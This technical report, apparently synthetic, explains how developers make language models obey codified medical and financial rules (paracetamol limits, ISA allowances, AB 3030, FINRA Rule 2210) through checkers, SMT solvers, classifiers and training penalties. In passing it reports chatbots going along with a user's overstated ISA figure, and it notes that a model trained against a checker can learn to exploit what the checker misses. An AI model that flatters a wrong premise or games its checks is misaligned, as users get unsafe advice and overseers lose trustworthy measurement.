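# Making language models follow explicit rules in medical and financial advice

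## The rules that medical and financial advice must obey

Many people now ask language models medical and financial questions. In a survey of 4,189 UK adults in September 2025, the consumer organisation Which? found that 17% always or often relied on AI for financial advice and 19% for medical advice. Professionals who answer such questions work under written rules. A drug label caps the daily dose, tax law caps what a saver may pay into an account, and a regulator may require a warning or ban a promise. A language model's basic design does not make its answers follow these rules, so developers have to add safeguards. They can penalise violations during training, set a limit on how often violations may occur, control the text as the model writes it, or check the finished answer before anyone reads it. These methods differ a good deal in what they can guarantee, which also depends on the rule.

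In this report, a codified rule is a requirement in a law, regulation, drug label or agreement that an answer either meets or breaks. A standard is a written requirement that takes judgement to apply. A checker is a program or model that takes an answer and the facts of the case and reports whether the answer breaks a rule. The violation rate is the share of answers that a stated checker marks as breaking a rule on a stated set of cases.

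### How a language model writes, and what fine-tuning changes

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities. A sampling procedure picks one token, the program adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats until the model produces a token that marks the end. The probability of a whole answer $y$ of $T$ tokens to a question $x$ is therefore a product:

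$$P(y \mid x) = P(y_1 \mid x)\,P(y_2 \mid x, y_1)\cdots P(y_T \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{T-1})$$

The model produces a dose in milligrams through this loop, just as it produces any other text. The program doesn't look up the legal maximum or add up the tablets unless a developer builds in a step to do so. Many current products let the model search the web or write out its working first, which often helps, but the final answer still comes from the same loop.

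The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are billions of numbers set during the original training. Fine-tuning adjusts those numbers by training the existing model further on a narrower set of examples or goals. If the examples are compliant answers, compliant continuations become more probable. Fine-tuning does not change the loop or give the program a list of rules to consult.

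### Five kinds of rule

Sorting the rules by what a checker would need to know is more useful here than dividing them into medical and financial rules.

Checking advice against a numeric limit only requires comparing two numbers, but getting the right numbers is harder. For paracetamol (acetaminophen in the United States), the usual adult maximum is 4,000 mg in 24 hours, with a lower limit for some patients, such as those who weigh little, drink heavily or have liver disease. "Take two 500 mg tablets every four hours" comes to 6,000 mg a day, although it contains no figure above 500. The same tablets every six hours come to exactly 4,000 mg, which is acceptable for most adults but too much for a patient with a lower limit or anyone also taking a cold remedy that contains paracetamol. A checker needs the dose, the interval, the other medicines and some facts about the patient, and the user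 may have mentioned only one of these.

The allowance for Individual Savings Accounts (ISAs), in which UK savers pay no tax on interest or gains, has the same structure. The government guide *Individual Savings Accounts (ISAs)* states that "Every tax year you can save up to £20,000 in one account" and that savers may split the allowance across several accounts. The tax year runs from 6 April to 5 April. Savers can put at most £4,000 of the total into a Lifetime ISA each year, and the government's overview, *Individual Savings Accounts*, adds conditions of age and residence. So a suggestion to put £9,000 into a cash ISA is fine for someone who has paid in nothing this tax year but wrong for someone who has already paid in £15,000. From 6 April 2027, savers under 65 will have a cash ISA limit of £12,000, according to the government's *ISA reform 2027 anti circumvention rules factsheet*. The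 correct limit will then depend on the saver's age, the type of account and the date of the payment.

Other rules require a statement. California's AB 3030, in force since January 1, 2025 according to *State Member Board Briefs* (2025), covers health facilities, clinics and physicians' offices that use generative AI to generate messages to patients about their health. The statute itself, the California Legislature's *AB-3030 Health care services* (2024), requires each message to include a disclaimer that generative AI produced it and clear instructions for reaching a human. The disclaimer must appear "prominently at the beginning of each communication" in a letter or email, stay on display throughout a chat or video, and be spoken at the start and end of an audio message. The law exempts messages about appointments or billing and any message "read and reviewed by a human licensed or certified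 health care provider".

A simple text search can find a disclaimer, but it can't determine whether a nurse read the message before it went out. Because messages reviewed by a nurse are exempt, one message can comply while an identical one does not. For chat, a banner that the clinic's own software keeps on the screen would meet the requirement more reliably than depending on the model to write a disclaimer.

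A checker for forbidden statements must account for what a sentence implies. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) oversees American broker-dealers, the firms that trade securities for customers. Paragraph (d)(1)(F) of its rule *2210. Communications with the Public* bars communications that "predict or project performance", suggest that past results will repeat, or contain exaggerated claims or forecasts. A filter that looks for suspicious keywords would wrongly flag "Past performance is no guarantee of future results", which complies, and miss "It has doubled every five years, and why would it stop now?", which breaks the rule without using any of those words.

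The ban has exceptions, and these can change. The rule long allowed three: price targets in analysts' research reports, the output of certain investment analysis tools, and invented examples that only illustrate the arithmetic. In October 2026 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approved a fourth, for projected performance and targeted returns. *Hybrid RIAs to get a head start on FINRA performance projections rule* (Almazora, 2026) explains that a firm using this exception must have written policies to keep projections relevant to their intended audience, give that audience the assumptions and risks behind the figures, and keep records of where the figures came from. The general prohibition remains, and FINRA does not intend the exception for broad retail advertising, according to Chief Investment Officer's *Broker/Dealer Firms Receive Green Light on Projecting Investment Performance,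 Targeted Returns*. The same sentence about an expected 8% return may therefore become lawful in a message to a pension fund but remain unlawful in an answer to the general public. The change also matters for the choice of method, because a model fine-tuned on the old rule must be retrained to reflect the new one, whereas a rule in a separate program only needs to be edited.

Some rules limit who may answer at all. In California, only a natural person with a medical licence may practise medicine. The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) concludes that an AI system therefore may not pass itself off as a physician, diagnose patients or treat them. Physicians may still use AI as a tool, and Utah has gone further with a pilot in which an AI system renews some prescriptions. The hard part for a checker is telling requests for information from requests for diagnosis or treatment.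 A user who asks for the usual adult dose of ibuprofen is requesting information. But if a user describes a week-old rash and a fever, then asks "what is it and what should I take?", they are requesting a diagnosis and a treatment, and a compliant model refers them to a clinician. A model could follow this rule perfectly by refusing every medical question, but that would make it useless, so any measurement of compliance must also count needless refusals.

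The last group of rules consists of standards, such as Rule 2210(d)(1)(A), which requires every communication from a member firm to be "fair and balanced" and give "a sound basis for evaluating the facts" about a security or service. It also forbids omitting a material fact if the omission would be misleading in context. Other paragraphs call for balanced treatment of risks and benefits, and for explanations that suit the audience. Two competent compliance officers could disagree about whether a paragraph on a bond fund needs more than one sentence on interest-rate risk. A model can check whether a communication meets these standards, but its verdict is also a matter of opinion, and no formula can prove it right.

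A single text can also mix these kinds of rules. Rule 2210 requires communications to be "fair and balanced", and a few paragraphs away it prohibits illustrations of tax-deferred growth from assuming a return above 10% a year. Some of its duties also depend on facts that are not in the answer. A written message sent to 25 or fewer retail investors within 30 days is "correspondence", but one sent to more than 25 is a "retail communication", which a qualified principal of the firm must generally approve before use. Turning such provisions into code is difficult enough to be a subject of its own.

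### What models do unprompted

The ISA allowance applies to the saver, AB 3030 to the clinic, and Rule 2210 to the broker-dealer, but none of these rules applies to a language model itself. A general chatbot may therefore break no law when its answer leads a user to break one. For this reason, the studies below measure whether answers agree with the rules, not whether any company acted illegally.

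In September 2025 Which? put 40 common questions on money, law, health and consumer rights to six AI tools, using a UK address and a clean browser each time, and its experts marked 228 answers. One question, about how to invest a "£25k annual ISA allowance", deliberately overstated the allowance, which was £20,000. Laughlin reports in *Can you trust AI?* that ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot missed the mistake and gave advice on investing the full £25,000, which could have led a saver to pay in more than the rules allow. Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity corrected the figure, and Meta AI and Perplexity also suggested where to put the other £5,000. Laughlin gives no result on this question for the sixth tool, Google's AI Overviews, which answered only 28 of the 40 questions.

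This is only one question, and all of these products now run on newer models, so the test cannot be used to estimate a violation rate. It does show one form a violation can take. Two widely used tools built their advice on the user's wrong figure, even though the limit is a single round number that the government publishes on a public page. The test does not show whether a model had learned the wrong allowance or would have given £20,000 if someone had simply asked for it. This matters because more training on the ISA rules might correct ignorance of the limit but would not necessarily correct a habit of going along with the user. The overall scores did not indicate which tools would catch the mistake either. Meta AI had the lowest score of the six, 55 out of 100, and caught it, while Copilot scored 68 and did not.

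Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) ran a larger study of required statements, *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*. They collected 500 questions that patients commonly type into search engines, 100 each on symptoms, emergencies, medication safety, mental health and test results. Between February and April 2025, they submitted each question three times to a series of models released from 2022 onwards, using the models' APIs with default settings. They used pattern matching and manual review to find explicit statements that the model was not a medical professional. Advice to consult a physician did not count, because it is not a statement about the model.

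| Release year of the models | Answers with a medical disclaimer |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 26.3% |
| 2023 | 12.4% |
| 2024 | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 0.97% |

The trend is steep, but the 2022 starting point comes from only one model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. Models from the same year also differed widely. Among the 2024 models, Gemini 1.5 Flash included a disclaimer in 57.2% of its answers and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2.5%. The 2025 figure averages four models, two of which, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, never produced a disclaimer. Disclaimers also weren't concentrated where a wrong answer could do the most harm. GPT-3.5 Turbo attached one to 80.7% of its mental health answers and to 0.3% of its answers on medication safety and drug interactions.

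Sharma and colleagues also tested models that interpret medical images and found that the more accurate models gave fewer disclaimers (a correlation of −0.64). This result should be treated with caution, because the study's average disclaimer rate for 2025, 1.05%, is hard to reconcile with the rates it reports for Gemini 2.0 Flash, which range from 26.0% to 68.8% depending on the type of image. If the correlation holds, it is evidence against the idea that better models will comply without further work. Rewarding a model for direct, useful answers won't necessarily teach it to include warnings.

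Sharma and colleagues measured how often models include a disclaimer without being asked, which by 2025 was almost never. Their percentages are not violation rates for AB 3030, because that law binds clinics and requires a different statement, that AI wrote the message. A chat product can also show a notice outside the model's text, which a test through a developer interface would miss.

For *Large language models management of complex medication regimens* (2025), Chase, Most and colleagues had four models draw up drug regimens for seven fictional intensive-care patients in the autumn of 2023. Seven critical-care pharmacists reviewed each regimen. They found at least one potentially life-threatening recommendation in 16.3% of their reviews of GPT-4 and 57.1% of their reviews of Claude 2. Models of that generation are long out of date, and these rates should not be applied to current ones.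 The experiment still shows that a dosing error can appear in a fluent sentence that names the right drug. One model proposed 250 mL of a concentrated salt solution, about eight times the 30 mL that clinicians typically give.

### Unlikely and impossible

Suppose that a developer fine-tunes a model until it almost never recommends too much paracetamol. Let $V$ be the set of all answers that break the dose rule for a given question $x$. The chance of a violation is the sum of the probabilities of those answers:

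$$P(V \mid x) = \sum_{y \in V} P(y \mid x)$$

Training can reduce this sum, perhaps by a great deal, but ordinarily not to zero. The standard formula for turning a token's score $z_i$ into a probability is $e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. Since $e^{z_i}$ is positive for any finite score, every token has some chance of appearing at every step. Many products discard the least likely tokens before sampling, but they do this without checking whether a token would break the rule. If a model gives a wrong number a high probability, this step keeps the wrong number and may discard the right one.

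Even if a model breaks a rule in only one answer in a thousand, a service that gives 10,000 answers a day will produce about ten violations a day. Whether that is tolerable depends on the rule. Ten missing disclaimers might lead a regulator to write to the clinic, while ten recommendations to take an overdose could kill someone. The violation rate is also an average over the questions the developer tested, and it may be much higher for one unusual type of patient.

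Developers can make a violation impossible only by changing the procedure around the model. A program can block any token that would put a stated dose over the limit, or hold back the finished answer until a checker has passed it. The guarantee covers only what the checker tests, and it depends on the facts the checker has. For example, a filter that blocks every daily total above 4,000 mg will still allow 4,000 mg for a patient whose liver disease nobody entered. "Fair and balanced" has no exact test to enforce, so a developer can at best make bad answers rare.

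## Turning a written rule into an automatic check

Penalising violations during training and blocking bad answers with a filter both require a checker that detects violations, and its mistakes affect both. To build a checker, a developer has to formalise the rule, which means translating it from ordinary language into code or logic that a computer can evaluate. The checker then has to work on free-text answers, and it may have only partial information about the circumstances of the people they concern.

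### The steps of a check

A checker for the paracetamol limit first extracts the recommended dose and interval from the answer. It then collects the patient's details, such as weight, illnesses and other medicines. Finally, it applies the rule to these values and returns a verdict. Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues (2026) build checkers this way in *interwhen*. A language model or a simple text parser extracts the values, ordinary code applies the rule, and the verdict is true, false or, when a value is missing, unknown.

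The dose rule itself is a sum and a comparison:

$$D = \sum_i d_i \times \frac{24}{h_i}, \qquad \text{violation if } D > L$$

Here $d_i$ is the number of milligrams of paracetamol in one dose of product $i$, $h_i$ is the number of hours between doses, and $L$ is the patient's daily limit.

The advice "two 500 mg tablets every four hours" passes a filter that enforces a 4,000 mg daily limit by searching for numbers above 4,000. The limit is correct, but the filter misses the violation because the daily total isn't in the text. The checker has to extract two tablets, 500 mg and four hours, then compute 1,000 × 24/4 = 6,000 mg. If the advice continues "but no more than eight tablets a day", the maximum drops to 4,000 mg. An extractor that misses this cap still computes 6,000 mg and rejects an acceptable answer.

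Now suppose the answer recommends two tablets every six hours, which comes to 4,000 mg a day, and the user is also taking four sachets a day of a cold remedy that contains 500 mg of paracetamol per sachet. The checker extracts the advice and adds up the dose correctly, but the user's real total is 6,000 mg a day. This time, better code for the rule would not help, because the checker is missing a fact about the case. Perhaps the user never mentioned the remedy, or gave a brand name that the checker couldn't match to its ingredients.

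A patient with a lower limit can expose a fault in the rule itself. Suppose a patient's record includes a limit of 3,000 mg, set by a clinician because of liver disease. If the program compares every total with 4,000 mg, the extraction and the facts are right but the evaluation is wrong, because the programmer applied the usual adult maximum to everyone. If nobody had recorded the liver disease, a missing fact would have led to the same wrong verdict. Developers need a log of every step to tell which error occurred and fix it.

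Even the last step can fail. "Take two tablets when the pain is bad" gives no interval between doses, so nobody can compute a daily total. A checker that can only return pass or fail will still return one of them, without any basis.

### False passes and false alarms

A checker can miss a violation (a false pass) or flag a compliant answer (a false alarm). When the checker is used as a filter, a false pass lets a violation reach the reader, and a false alarm withholds good advice. When it is used in training, the model can learn to exploit whatever the checker misses.

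When violations are rare, a checker that looks accurate can still produce mostly false alarms. Imagine 10,000 answers, of which 100 break a rule, and a checker that catches 90% of violations but wrongly flags 5% of compliant answers. It catches 90 violations, misses 10 and flags 495 answers that were fine, so about 85% of its flags are false alarms. Its errors also distort any violation rate measured with it. If $v$ is the true rate, $m$ the share of violations that the checker misses and $a$ the share of compliant answers that it flags, the measured rate is

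$$\hat{v} = v(1-m) + (1-v)a$$

In this example that comes to 5.85%, although the true rate is 1%. A developer can reduce one kind of error by making the checker stricter or more lenient, but this usually increases the other kind.

### Hand-written code

A few lines of ordinary code are enough to check a numeric limit. A programmer can test the ISA rule on a payment that brings the total to exactly £20,000 and on another that goes a pound over. They can also add the new cash limit before it takes effect in April 2027. The same inputs always give the same result, and an auditor can read the code. The drawback is that somebody has to write every rule and every exception to it.

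Language models can now write much of the checking code. Bhat and colleagues have one generate it from a policy document. In a stricter variant, the model writes a formal specification of the policy in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, then the checker, then a proof that the checker matches the specification. A person has to review only the specification. But the proof cannot establish that the specification captures the English text. The checker also depends on a language model extracting variables correctly, so Bhat and colleagues state that their guarantee holds "modulo any LLM-based variable extraction errors".

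### Logic formulas and solvers

Another approach is to write the rule as logical formulas and pass them to a solver. A satisfiability solver searches for values of the unknowns that make every statement in a set true. Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) extends this to statements with arithmetic and other mathematics. Suppose the statements are that the daily total is 4,000 mg, that the limit is 3,000 mg for a patient with liver disease and 4,000 mg otherwise, and that the total is within the limit. The solver finds a solution in which the patient has no liver disease. If the statement that the patient has liver disease is added, no solution exists.

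When facts about the patient are missing, the checking program can run two searches, one for a situation in which the answer complies with the rule and one for a situation in which it breaks the rule. Both situations must be consistent with what is known. If only the search for a violation succeeds, the answer breaks the rule whatever the missing facts are. If both succeed, the verdict depends on the missing facts, and comparing the two situations shows what to ask the patient.

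*Neuro-Symbolic Compliance* (Hsia, Yu and Jiang, 2026) applied SMT to 87 penalty cases from Taiwan's Financial Supervisory Commission. A language model wrote the relevant law and the facts of each case as SMT code. The solver then checked whether they were consistent with the statement that no penalty was due. In one case, an insurer's capital was 111% of its risk capital, the benchmark for the risks it carried. Under the encoded law, an insurer with a ratio from 50% up to 150% must carry out an improvement plan, among other measures. This insurer had submitted a plan but not carried it out, so the solver found a contradiction, which proves a violation under the law as encoded. Hsia and colleagues left open any facts missing from the case report, so the result did not depend on guesses about them. A further search found that the smallest change that would make the case lawful was to carry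 out the plan.

Manual review found the model's code correct on the first attempt in 75 of the 87 cases (86.2%). The errors included contradictory constraints and fines that the code should have set to zero but didn't. The score is respectable, because each case needed about 31 constraints on average and any error made the whole case count as wrong.

The design makes the task easier than checking new advice. The regulator had already imposed a penalty in every case, and the system regenerated the code whenever the solver failed to find the violation. An advice service doesn't know the right verdict in advance. Because none of the cases was lawful, there is also no way to measure how often the system would flag a lawful case by mistake. Hsia and colleagues also report that the system was 100% accurate at working out how to make cases lawful, compared with 33% for a language model alone, but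 they used the solver's own results as the correct answers.

### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

Amazon sells a checker that combines language models with an SMT solver. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless, Buliani and colleagues, 2025) describes the method and reports soundness above 99%. A later version of the paper, by An, Bayless and colleagues, gives a detailed breakdown. Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, made the checker generally available in August 2025. In *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), AWS promised "mathematically rigorous guarantees" that answers follow a customer's rules.

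The customer starts with a policy document. A language model splits it into passages and translates each into variables and rules. The system merges these into one policy model, which the customer's experts can inspect and correct. When a chatbot later answers a question, three language models separately translate the exchange into premises (the facts assumed) and a conclusion (the claim made). The solver tests whether the translations agree in meaning. By default, the system marks the exchange as ambiguous unless all three agree. AWS's *Validate your Automated Reasoning policy test results* also describes this design for customers. If the translations agree, the solver checks whether the conclusion follows from the policy and the premises. It returns "valid" only when the conclusion must be true, and "satisfiable" when it could be true or false.

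An and colleagues illustrate this with an invented park. A senior visitor with $35.40 asks about entry in the low season, and a chatbot wrongly replies that the money is not enough. The ticket costs $35.75 with tax at the normal senior discount, but the policy also lets visitors buy credits at 60 cents on the dollar in exchange for a smaller discount. Using $15 of credit brings the total cost down to about $35.34. The solver found this option and returned "satisfiable". Two Claude models from 2025, Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.1, accepted the chatbot's reply even with extended reasoning.

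An and colleagues ran their main test on 563 question-and-answer pairs about policy documents, three times each, for a total of 1,689 decisions. They compared their system, using policy models that no expert had corrected, with language models that read the document and judged the answer directly.

| Checker | Wrong answers approved (of 558) | Valid answers confirmed (of 1,131) | Soundness |
|---|---|---|---|
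| Solver, three translations must agree | 10 | 169 (14.9%) | 99.4% |
| Solver, one translation | 27 | 317 (28.0%) | 98.4% |
| Three model judges, all must agree | 30 | 366 (32.4%) | 98.2% |
| One model judge with extended thinking | 49 | 622 (55.0%) | 97.1% |

Soundness here is the share of all decisions that were not wrong approvals. The strictest setting made 10 wrong approvals in 1,689 decisions, so its soundness was 99.4%. A checker that approved nothing would score 100%, and the strictest setting left about 85% of the valid answers unconfirmed. An and colleagues argue that this is acceptable because a wrong approval does more harm than sending a good answer for revision or to a human agent. That is reasonable for a refund or a loan, provided the firm can handle the number of answers that need revision or human review.

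For someone reading an approved answer, the most important figure is the share of approved answers that are wrong. The strict system approved 179 answers, and 10 of them were wrong, about one in 18. The single judge with extended thinking approved 671, and 49 were wrong, about one in 14, but it confirmed nearly four times as many valid answers. On this test, the solver made an approval only somewhat more trustworthy. These shares depend on the mix of right and wrong answers, and the researchers made most of the wrong ones by mechanically altering correct ones, so real chatbot errors could give different results.

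Experts spent several hours correcting the policy model for an airline's refund policy by hand, which raised the share of valid answers confirmed from 25% to 45.5% and cut wrong approvals from two to none. However, the test contained only 18 answers that should have been rejected, and the experts had used some of the test questions while making their corrections.

### Trained classifiers and model judges

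A developer can also skip the formula and have a model read the answer and classify it. This handles indirect wording much better than a keyword filter, and nobody has to define variables. *FinGuard* (Dou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trained such a classifier for Chinese financial regulation.

One classifier for financial violations began with 3,120 public documents from Chinese regulators. A large language model extracted prohibited behaviours and examples of violations, and a clustering program grouped similar ones. Three senior financial experts then resolved overlaps and added missing types, which produced 11 categories, such as money laundering, consumer rights violations and data falsification, with 35 subcategories. Models also wrote the training questions and answers. Each violating question was paired with a harmless one in similar wording, such as "How to fabricate financial statements"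 with "How to identify fabricated financial statements". This should make the classifier less likely to rely on suspicious words.

Several models labelled the roughly 1.4 million training answers by majority vote. Dou and colleagues compared these labels with human labels on only 50 examples, and the two sets matched well. If the models misread a regulation in the same way, the classifier would have learned their mistake, and a check of 50 examples across 35 subcategories could easily have missed it.

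Three experts labelled the 1,020 question-and-answer pairs in the final test, so it did not depend on those votes. FinGuard's F1 scores were 90.23 on questions and 85.43 on answers. F1 runs from 0 to 100 here and combines the share of flags that are right with the share of violations caught. GPT-5.1 scored 74.26 and 64.09 without special training. The specialised data made a large difference, since FinGuard's base model, which has only 8 billion parameters, scored 16.69 and 22.91 before training.

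Much of that advantage disappeared on unfamiliar rules. FinGuard scored 68.42 on consumer-protection policies from outside the training data. All 100 test questions were violations, so false alarms were impossible, and the score means that FinGuard caught 52 violations. After further training on questions generated from the new policy documents, it caught 88 and scored 93.62. However, a classifier that flagged every question would have scored 100 on this test. Dou and colleagues therefore show that the method can adapt quickly to a new policy, but not how many harmless questions the adapted version would block.

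General models used as judges also tend to treat anything worrying as illegal. In the Taiwanese study, a language model listed an average of 6.4 violations per case without the solver and 5.1 with it. For one insurer, the extra items included the lack of a contingency plan, though the law only recommended having one.

### Errors in translation

Solvers are very reliable at logic, so most of the risk in the formal approach comes from translating English into formulas. A formula can be grammatical and still mean the wrong thing. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety methods for AI agents, reports a benchmark on which GPT-4o translated task descriptions into a formal planning language. Of its translations, 96.1% were valid in form, but only 24.8% had the right meaning. The best fine-tuned model reached 34.2%. A checker built on a mistranslated rule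 gives false assurance, because it can correctly prove that an answer satisfies the formula even when the answer breaks the original rule.

These percentages should not be applied to dose limits or tax rules, because they come from one benchmark of planning problems and a model released in 2024. Dantas and colleagues themselves rate the evidence for most of the survey's main claims as very weak. In *Stratified Consistency Distillation for Natural Language Formalization*, Hou, Erata and colleagues (2026) found the same kind of difficulty with SMT, also with models well below the current frontier. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model to translate English sentences into SMT formulas, which raised the share of first attempts that matched the reference formula from 15.6% to 44.1%. To compare two formulas, they had a solver search for any situation in which one was true and the other false.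 If none exists, the formulas mean the same thing, however different they look.

Amazon's system can reach 99.4% soundness despite such errors because it withholds approval when its translations disagree. Comparing translations can reveal a misread answer but not a mistake in the policy model, which the system builds in advance from the customer's document and reuses for every answer. AWS therefore advises customers to test the rules separately from the translation of questions and answers.

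Exceptions are a common source of mistakes in the policy model. The airline's policy began by denying refunds to anyone who missed a flight that operated, and a later passage allowed them for passengers refused boarding. The automatic translation turned both passages into unconditional rules. These rules contradict each other for a passenger refused boarding, so the solver caught the mistake. If the translation had dropped the later passage, the solver would have found no contradiction, and the checker would have kept rejecting correct answers. FINRA's ban on performance projections is also a broad prohibition followed by exceptions.

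A formula also can't use a concept that nobody has defined. For *NeuroSTAR* (2026), a system that translates requirements into logic about sequences of events, missing vocabulary was the main obstacle to formalising driving law. To apply a lower dose limit to heavy drinkers, the dose checker needs a variable for heavy drinking and a threshold for what counts as heavy.

A sentence in English can have more than one correct translation into logic. *FOL-Proof* (Clark and Katz, 2026) cites audits of translation datasets in which up to 48% of sentences had several legitimate readings. "Every student read a book" may mean one shared book or a different book for each student. The paper's program uses a hand-built grammar of English to derive the possible readings and a solver to test whether a model's formula matches any of them. This catches a dropped "not" or an "every" that has become "some",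 but it cannot determine which reading the regulator intended. The airline's policy was ambiguous in this way. Passengers "may be entitled" to a refund after a five-hour delay, but the wording did not make clear whether that included those who travelled anyway, and only the airline could settle the question.

### Whether the verdict depends on the rule

Using a model as the judge avoids having to formalise the rule, but the model may not apply the rule it is given. Even with the text of a regulation in the prompt, it may rely on what it learned in training or on how bad the case sounds. *Verdict Without the Rule* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) tested this with five models and up to 200 cases in each of 20 areas of regulation and platform policy, keeping each case fixed and changing only the rule.

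Deleting the rule changed about 5% of verdicts. Replacing it with a rule from an unrelated area changed about 8%, and changing "must" to "must not" changed 7%. Yet the four general-purpose models were right in 90 to 92% of cases with the original rule. The fifth model, a safety classifier that the researchers adapted to a task it was not built for, was right about half the time.

One explanation is that many of the cases were easy. Hardly anyone needs to read the regulation to see the problem with a company selling patients' records without telling them. Sadhu and colleagues therefore isolated the cases in which deleting the rule turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. In those cases, replacing the rule with an unrelated one changed 73% to 100% of verdicts. So the models did use the rule when they needed it, at least in the cases this method could identify. The experiment cut the rule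 text off at 300 characters, which must sometimes have removed the decisive clause. The results don't show that model judges ignore rules, but the judges' accuracy on ordinary cases is poor evidence that they follow the text.

That matters most when a rule changes. A judge that learned FINRA's old ban on projections might keep flagging messages that the October 2026 exception allows, even with the new text in its prompt. A test set of typical cases would show little of the problem, because the old and new rules give the same verdict on most of them. The developer should test the judge on cases where the verdicts differ, using each version of the rule in turn. Telling the model to pay attention to the rule doesn't replace this test. When Sadhu and colleagues required models to quote the relevant clause before deciding, none improved significantly, and one became 2.8 percentage points less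 accurate on the cases the requirement was meant to improve.

### Why standards resist coding

These checks assume that an answer either meets a rule or breaks it. FINRA's "fair and balanced" standard gives a developer no quantity to extract and no threshold to compare it with. Bhat and colleagues face the same problem with customer-service guidelines such as "prioritize customer satisfaction". A developer can code a substitute rule, such as requiring any answer that recommends a fund to mention at least one risk. But an answer that praises a fund for five paragraphs and ends with "all investments carry risk" would pass, while a short, accurate reply that names a fund and explains its fees might fail. The developer invented the substitute rule, and satisfying it is weak evidence that an answer meets FINRA's standard.

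A program may be able to check part of a regulation even when it can't check the rest. For example, it can check Rule 2210's 10% cap on assumed returns in certain illustrations, while a model or a compliance officer judges whether the whole message is balanced. FinGuard's results fit this division. Its scores on questions were highest for data security (96.34), where Dou and colleagues describe the rules as procedural and clearly defined. They were lowest for corruption and the improper transfer of benefits (82.11), where a verdict depends on intent and context.

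More training data may narrow that gap, but disagreement among human experts limits how far. The three experts who labelled FinGuard's test set initially agreed on 86.9% of labels. After discussion, they revised 108 labels and discarded 30 question-and-answer pairs on which they still could not agree, since those pairs had no correct verdict for a checker to match.

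## Adding a rule-violation penalty to the training loss

Once a checker exists, a developer can use its rule while the model is still learning. Fine-tuning works by making one number, the training loss, as small as possible. If breaking a rule makes that number larger, training will push the model away from answers that break it. The usual form is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\, C$$

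The task loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}$ measures how badly the model performs its ordinary task. For a language model, it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to a reference answer. The penalty $C$ is zero or close to zero when the output obeys the rule, and larger when the output breaks the rule. The penalty weight $\lambda$ sets how much a violation counts relative to the task loss. At $\lambda = 0$ the rule has no effect, while a very large $\lambda$ can make the model sacrifice useful answers to avoid violations.

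### Penalising a number

The penalty is easy to write for a model that outputs the dose as a number. With $D$ for the daily total and $L$ for the patient's limit, a hinge penalty is

$$C_{\text{hinge}} = \frac{\max(0,\; D - L)}{L}$$

A total of 6,000 mg against a limit of 4,000 mg gives 0.5, and any total up to 4,000 mg gives zero. Dividing by $L$ puts drugs with very different limits on the same scale. The hinge has a sharp corner at the limit, so some developers prefer a smooth version:

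$$C_{\text{smooth}} = \frac{1}{k}\ln\!\left(1 + e^{\,k(D-L)/L}\right)$$

The constant $k$ sets how closely the curve follows the hinge. With $k = 10$, the penalty is 0.501 at 6,000 mg, 0.069 at exactly 4,000 mg and 0.008 at 3,000 mg. The smooth version also gives a small penalty to doses that comply, which pushes the model's recommendations below the limit. That may be welcome for paracetamol, but it distorts advice for a saver who wants to use the whole ISA allowance. A larger $k$ reduces this effect.

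Al Machot, Horsch and Ullah (2024), in *Symbolic-AI-Fusion Deep Learning (SAIF-DL)*, give both forms for a battery whose charging voltage must not exceed 4.2 volts. They tested the general idea on a simpler task, training a small network to classify pairs of random numbers between 0 and 1. The correct label was 1 if the two numbers added up to more than 1, and the rule required a 1 whenever the first number was above 0.8. The penalty raised rule satisfaction from 0.78 to 0.95 and accuracy from 89.3% to 92.7%. But the rule contradicts the correct label in about a tenth of the cases it covers, such as 0.85 and 0.10, so no model could have scored perfectly on both measures. In those cases, the penalty weight determines whether the model favors the rule or the label.

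### Why the hinge does not work on text

A dose exists only once sampling has picked the tokens for a strength, a number of tablets and an interval, because a language model has no separate output for the dose.

Training needs a gradient, which measures how much the loss would change if each parameter moved very slightly. Suppose the model has written "1,000 mg every" and the sampling procedure has picked "4 hours". A tiny change in the parameters might lower the probability of "4 hours" from 0.070 to 0.069. With the same random draw, the procedure would almost certainly pick "4 hours" again. The daily total would still be 6,000 mg and the hinge penalty would still be 0.5, so the gradient is zero. At the rare points where the choice flips to "6 hours", the total jumps to 4,000 mg and the gradient does not exist. The checker has found a violation, but the training program has no gradient to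 show how the parameters should change to reduce it.

One way around this is reinforcement learning, which scores whole sampled answers and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The other is to penalise the probabilities directly, since they change smoothly with the parameters.

### Semantic loss

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, proposed the standard penalty of this kind. Semantic loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the output satisfies the rule. If $V$ is again the set of answers that break the rule for question $x$, then

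$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sem}} = -\ln \sum_{y \notin V} P(y \mid x) = -\ln\bigl(1 - P(V \mid x)\bigr)$$

The loss is zero when all the probability is on permitted answers, and it grows without limit as the permitted probability approaches zero. It depends only on which answers the rule permits, so two formulas with the same meaning give the same loss. Older methods that replace "and" and "or" with arithmetic on degrees of truth lack this property. When Xu and colleagues tried one, the result depended on how they wrote the formula, and neither of the two versions they tried gave the network anything useful to learn from.

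Suppose the model is advising an adult who has a limit of 4,000 mg and takes no other paracetamol, and that it considers only three continuations after "1,000 mg every".

| Continuation | Daily total | Probability | Permitted | Gradient on the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 4,000 mg | 0.90 | yes | −0.068 |
| 4 hours | 6,000 mg | 0.07 | no | +0.070 |
| 8 hours | 3,000 mg | 0.03 | yes | −0.002 |

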